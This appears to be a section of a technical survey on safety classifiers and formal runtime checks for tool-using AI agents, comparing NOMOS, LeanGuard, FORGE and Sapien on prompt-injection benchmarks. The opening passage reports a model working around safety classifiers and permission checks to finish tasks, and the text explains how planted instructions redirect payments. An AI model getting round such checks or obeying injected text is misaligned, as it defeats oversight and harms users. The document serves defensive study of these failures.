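The *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 does not mention the classifiers in its summary of the training process. The two models have identical weights, so Anthropic did not adapt a separate version to Fable's stricter filters, though the shared model could still have trained with some filter in place. But Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier after release, so even a model that had learned to work with the original filter would soon have run with a different one. ReGuard is likewise added to models that never trained with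 it.

Based on the shielding results alone, part of Fable's loss should be avoidable. The model presumably still begins some answers with wording that triggers the classifier when other wording would have been just as useful. Rerouting those answers reduces the loss but can't eliminate it.

However, those results assume a shield that the agent can't fool. A classifier judges text that the model chooses. If the classifier misses harmful answers that contain unusual wording, training with the filter in place may reward that wording. The model would then learn the filter's mistakes along with its rules. During internal use, Anthropic found cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a user's task. These and a few related cases made up less than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, but they suggest that a model under pressure to finish a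 task can treat a filter as an obstacle. A developer who trained with the filter in place would need a second, independent check on the answers that pass.

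## Written and formally checked rules for language model agents

An independent check is easier to build when a language model acts through tools than when it only writes. An assistant that pays a bill makes a *tool call*, such as

send_money(recipient = "account 4471", amount = 100, subject = "December bill")

A tool call has a name and a fixed list of arguments, and it runs against records such as the account's past payments. A program can test the call against a rule like "never send a file to an address the user did not name" by looking up the address in a list, but it can't use such a lookup to determine whether a paragraph is misleading.

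*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) sorts rules for agents into four classes. Rules in one class can be checked from the current tool call alone. Another class also requires a record of earlier events, such as where a payee's account number came from, and a third limits how long ago those events happened. The fourth class depends on the meaning of free text, including text inside tool calls such as the body of an email, and formal checking can't judge that meaning.

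*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) measured how often attacks succeed despite a guard that checks an agent's tool calls. The attacks used *prompt injection*, in which someone plants text in a document or message and the agent mistakes it for an instruction. In customer-service and travel tasks where the harm lay only in the agent's reply, attacks succeeded in 41.0% of runs without the guard and 30.2% with it.

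### Three checks on one invoice

*AgentDojo* (2024) introduced a widely used benchmark of the same name, with 97 user tasks in banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. In one banking task, the user asks the assistant to pay the bill in "bill-december-2023.txt". The assistant has to open the file, find the account number and send the money. It might misread the bill, or the file might contain a planted instruction to pay someone else.

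The simplest check is a pattern rule. *AgentSpec* (2025) presents a small language for writing such rules, each with a triggering event, a condition and a response. For example, if the agent starts a payment and the amount is above a threshold, the system asks the user to confirm.

A learned classifier instead reads the file and estimates whether it contains a planted instruction. The agent can fail its task even when the classifier is right. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested a detector with OpenAI's GPT-4o on AgentDojo tasks that contained planted text. The share of banking tasks completed fell from 78.2% to 34.5%, perhaps because a system that withholds a suspicious file also withholds the bill in it. The paper also found a flaw in the invoice task. The planted text replaces the bill's details, so the agent can't pay the real bill with or without the detector.

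*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested a formal policy that permits payments only to recipients whom the user has named or who appear in the account's transaction history. The rule blocked every payment to the attacker's account. It also blocked payment of a legitimate December bill, because the company's account number appeared only in the bill file. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent made an unrequested payment to someone in the transaction history, which the rule allows. With a different model, the agent did this in 11 of 140 runs, paying a total of $41,250.

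| Check | Blocks or delays wrongly | Lets through | Who must write it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rule: confirm any payment above $500 | The user's monthly rent of $900 | $50 to the wrong account | A developer, in a few lines |
| Learned classifier | An honest bill that happens to read like a planted instruction | A wrong payment caused by the agent's own misreading | People who collect and label examples, then set a threshold |
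| Formal payee rule | The first bill from a new company | An unrequested payment to a known payee | Someone who knows the payment policy, and an engineer who defines its terms |

### Turning a written policy into rules

NOMOS, which Yu and colleagues built at the company Corners, converts a policy document into rules that a program checks before each tool call. Each rule lists the tools it covers, a condition and the policy sentence it came from. A *forbidden* rule blocks those tools while the condition holds, and a *precondition* blocks them until the condition holds. Engineers prepare a fixed list of possible conditions and write the code that evaluates them. The program takes its facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so the agent can't satisfy a rule by claiming that the user agreed.

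A language model proposes the rules in five separate attempts, and NOMOS keeps those that win a majority vote. NOMOS also tests whether each rule can work. One retail policy required authenticating the customer first, and the model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication had taken place. The blocked tools included the two that perform authentication, so no conversation could have got past the rule. NOMOS repaired it by removing those two tools from the list of blocked tools.

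Such faults were common. NOMOS repaired or rejected 29 of 79 proposed rules for an airline and 7 of 53 for a retailer. Yu and colleagues also ran a separate trial with the tests switched off, and 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not function.

A rule can pass these tests and still be wrong. One telecom policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The compiled rule banned payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time they are appropriate. Yu and colleagues caught the error by running the rule on recorded conversations, where it would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. NOMOS also tests rules one at a time, so two rules that each work alone can block each other. The realizability check for robots described earlier tests the whole requirement for this kind of conflict.

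### What LeanGuard and FORGE prove

Sankar and colleagues' system, LeanGuard, uses policies written in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. For three customer-service domains, a language model drafted the rules and people corrected them, which produced 45 rules in 583 lines. LeanGuard allows a call only if

(at least one permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no prohibition holds) ∧ (every check ran without error)

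The last condition means missing data leads to a refusal. Requirements can also refer to earlier events. For example, the agent must look up an order before changing it, and a customer's confirmation allows one exact action, only once.

Sankar and colleagues prove that the program allows a call only when the call and the recorded history satisfy the policy's mathematical definition. Lean checks this proof when engineers build the policy, so the system doesn't have to prove anything during a conversation. As with a verified shield, the guarantee depends on the accuracy of what people supply, in this case the rules and the recorded facts.

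Unlike the shields computed from games, LeanGuard doesn't need to look ahead, because refusing a tool call can't violate a policy that only restricts calls and never requires one. Such a policy is easy to enforce, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the agent can finish its task.

FORGE, the system that Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) describe in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, uses Datalog, a language originally developed for querying databases. It records which earlier messages and tool results could have influenced each action. One of its rules is, in effect,

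deny(a) if external_send(a) ∧ tainted(a) ∧ has_secret(a)

An action is "tainted" if it depends on untrusted material, even through several steps, and "has_secret" marks actions that depend on sensitive data in the same way. An agent may email a summary of a public report to an outsider, but not after reading both a stranger's document and a confidential file. FORGE assumes that a message depends on everything in the model's context, including text it did not use. This assumption makes FORGE less likely to miss a leak but more likely to block a harmless email.

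Its guarantee requires that every relevant action passes through the monitor and that the recorded facts are accurate.

### Tasks completed with and without the check

Each row of the table compares agents on harmless tasks with and without a check, using the same models in both columns. τ²-bench simulates customer-service conversations, and DTap is a security benchmark that includes ordinary tasks.

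| Check | Benchmark and models | Completed without | Completed with |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE, provenance policy | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 83.7% | 62.5% |
| FORGE, information-flow policy | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 83.7% | 33.2% |
| NOMOS | AgentDojo banking, Gemma 4 26B | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| NOMOS | AgentDojo travel, Gemma 4 26B | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| NOMOS | AgentDojo office work, Gemma 4 26B | 87.5% | 65.0% |
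| NOMOS | AgentDojo Slack, Gemma 4 26B | 90.5% | 14.3% |
| LeanGuard | τ²-bench, five Qwen models | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| LeanGuard, read-only permissions | DTap, five Qwen models | 53.1% | 12.5% |
| FORGE | τ²-bench airline, three frontier models | 74.7% | 81.5% |

The FORGE agents completed more airline tasks with the check than without it. Breaking the airline's policy in these tasks often leaves the booking records wrong, which counts as a failure. When the check refuses an action, the agent has a chance to correct itself. NOMOS also raised the success rate on airline tasks, from 39.2% to 47.6%, although that difference could be due to chance. Neither system changed the success rate much on retail tasks.

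Agents using LeanGuard repeated fewer blocked calls when they were told which rule a call had broken and given a hint. They also completed 70.9% of τ²-bench tasks, compared with 68.9% when they learned only that the call had not run, but this difference may be due to chance.

LeanGuard can also search for a similar call that the policy permits, much as projection finds the closest safe action for a robot. Sankar and colleagues tried this on 252 recorded refusals caused by wrong arguments. For 88 of them, the search found a call and proved that the policy permitted it, typically in 2 milliseconds. Most of these corrections sent a refund to the customer's original payment method. The agents never received the corrections, so the effect on task completion is unknown.

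Checking a rule takes almost no time. NOMOS needed about 3 microseconds per decision, and FORGE's median was below a millisecond. Handling refusals takes longer because the agent has to reason again. On AgentDojo, runs, including attacked ones, averaged 5.93 seconds without FORGE, 7.70 with its provenance policy and 10.18 with its information-flow policy. Using a language model as the checker also adds time. When Yu and colleagues had one read the whole conversation before each change to the records, airline conversations averaged 37.1 seconds, compared with 21.3 with NOMOS.

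### Forbidden tasks and coarse checks

When agents complete fewer tasks under a policy, the loss can come partly from the safety requirement itself and partly from over-restriction, the two sources separated earlier for shields. The two FORGE policies on AgentDojo help to distinguish them. Both reduced the attack success rate from 14.1% to below 1%, but agents completed 29 percentage points fewer tasks under the information-flow policy than under the provenance policy. The information-flow policy forbids any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted material, while the provenance policy checks whether the user asked for the action and where its target came from. Since the information-flow policy stopped hardly any more attacks, the additional loss seems to come mainly from over-restriction. Agents lost another 21 points even under the provenance policy, and the results don't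 show how much of that loss came from each source.

LeanGuard's large loss on DTap has a different cause. Sankar and colleagues gave the agents permission to read customers' records but not to change anything. In 1,918 harmless cases, an agent succeeded without the guard and failed with it. In about half of these, LeanGuard had refused to register a medical patient, and most of the others needed a booking, a trade, an email or some other change. A check that failed for lack of usable information was the first obstacle in only 103 cases. Agents completed 75.1% of telecom tasks, which rarely required changes, without the guard and 75.3% with it. Recovering most of the lost tasks would therefore require broader permissions rather than a more precise check.

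In the banking test, the agent succeeded in four fewer of the 48 runs with NOMOS, a loss of 8.3 percentage points. NOMOS refused three payments in the harmless runs. Two would have paid the December bill, which the written policy forbids paying, and the third was a refund that the agent was sending to the wrong account. The rest of the loss came from runs in which NOMOS refused nothing, so it was probably due to chance.

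Other refusals were plain errors. The airline's policy forbids changing the flights on a basic-economy ticket but permits a cabin upgrade. The same tool makes both changes, and the compiled rule blocked both. In a travel task, NOMOS refused a request to "add an event" because "add" was missing from its list of verbs that count as a request.

The Slack result is harder to classify. Suppose a user asks the assistant to summarise an article that Bob posted and send it to the team. The assistant finds Bob's link by reading messages, which is also how it would find a link planted by an attacker, and a rule that permits only targets the user named refuses both. With an earlier version of the Slack rules, which did not check the targets of some tools, agents completed 57.1% of harmless tasks, but 15 of 105 attacks succeeded. After NOMOS added the missing checks, no attack succeeded and agents completed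 14.3% of harmless tasks. The rule is too coarse if the organisation wants its assistant to open links from colleagues, and someone then has to define which links are trustworthy. Otherwise, the organisation's own policy excludes those tasks.

### Writing a policy for each task

Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, argue that a general-purpose assistant needs a new policy for every request, because an action such as sending money can be right for a refund but wrong for an inbox summary. In their system, a language model writes the policy from the user's request and the tools' documentation, before the agent reads anything else. For a refund to "the person who sent me money last week", the policy can require the agent to list the transactions first, then permit a payment only to one of last week's senders and only for an amount on the list.

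For the December bill, such a policy could permit a payment to the account printed in that one file, which the fixed payee rule forbids. An attacker who altered the file could then redirect the payment. Tiffany and colleagues report that agents with Sapien had success rates within a few percent of those of unrestricted agents. Sapien's policies also ruled out 93% to 95% of AgentDojo's attacks, even assuming the attacker fully controlled the agent.

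A policy for a single task can also be too narrow. Progent is another system in which a language model writes a policy for each request. When Yu and colleagues tested it on the banking tasks, agents completed 62.5% of them, compared with 70.8% under NOMOS's fixed rules. There were only 16 different tasks, so the difference may be due to chance.

CaMeL, a design from 2025, has a model write the program for the task before it sees any tool's output. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that this approach completes a reasonable share of tasks only if the tool descriptions specify the format of every result. Yu and colleagues cite a success rate of 77% with CaMeL in its best-known configuration and 84% without it. They also cite losses of 3 to 32 percentage points across six configurations.

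### What remains unproved

When a language model translates a policy into formal rules, no proof shows that the translation is correct. Palumbo and colleagues warn that the model may omit a clause, misstate a condition or add a rule that the policy doesn't support. They recommend checking that every requirement has a rule and that every rule has a basis in the policy text.

Missing rules are easy to overlook because they cause no refusals. NOMOS extracted rules from only 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy. Of the 40 violations that still occurred under its rules, 21 broke two clauses it had no rule for. In a travel test, a clause allowed only calendar events whose title and participants the user had requested. The compiled rule checked only that the user had requested some change, and the agent created an event that an attacker had planted. According to Yu and colleagues, rules that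 a language model wrote for AgentSpec had a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96% in tests on robots and similar agents, so their flags were usually correct but they missed nearly three in ten dangerous cases.

A correct rule can still be applied to false information. VeriGuard, another system from 2025, proves that its policy code meets a formal specification, but Yu and colleagues note that a language model still converts the agent's data into the code's inputs at each check. *ShieldAgent* (2025) similarly describes a system that generates a plan, with tools, for deciding whether each condition in a rule is true. If the model wrongly reports that the user approved a payment, the code will apply the rule as if the user had approved it.

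LeanGuard's guarantee has the same limit, because it covers whether a confirmation is on record, not whether the customer gave it. In the τ²-bench tests, a language model stood in for the screen on which customers would confirm an action, and Sankar and colleagues found that some of its confirmations were incorrect. If such a model wrongly reported approval for one in every 200 unapproved payments, a system with a flawless proof would still let those payments through.

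A payment service can avoid this risk by having the user press a button, which a program can record exactly. Other conditions can't be replaced with an exact check like this. For example, Sapien's policies can require that an email faithfully summarise a document, and a language model has to judge whether it does.
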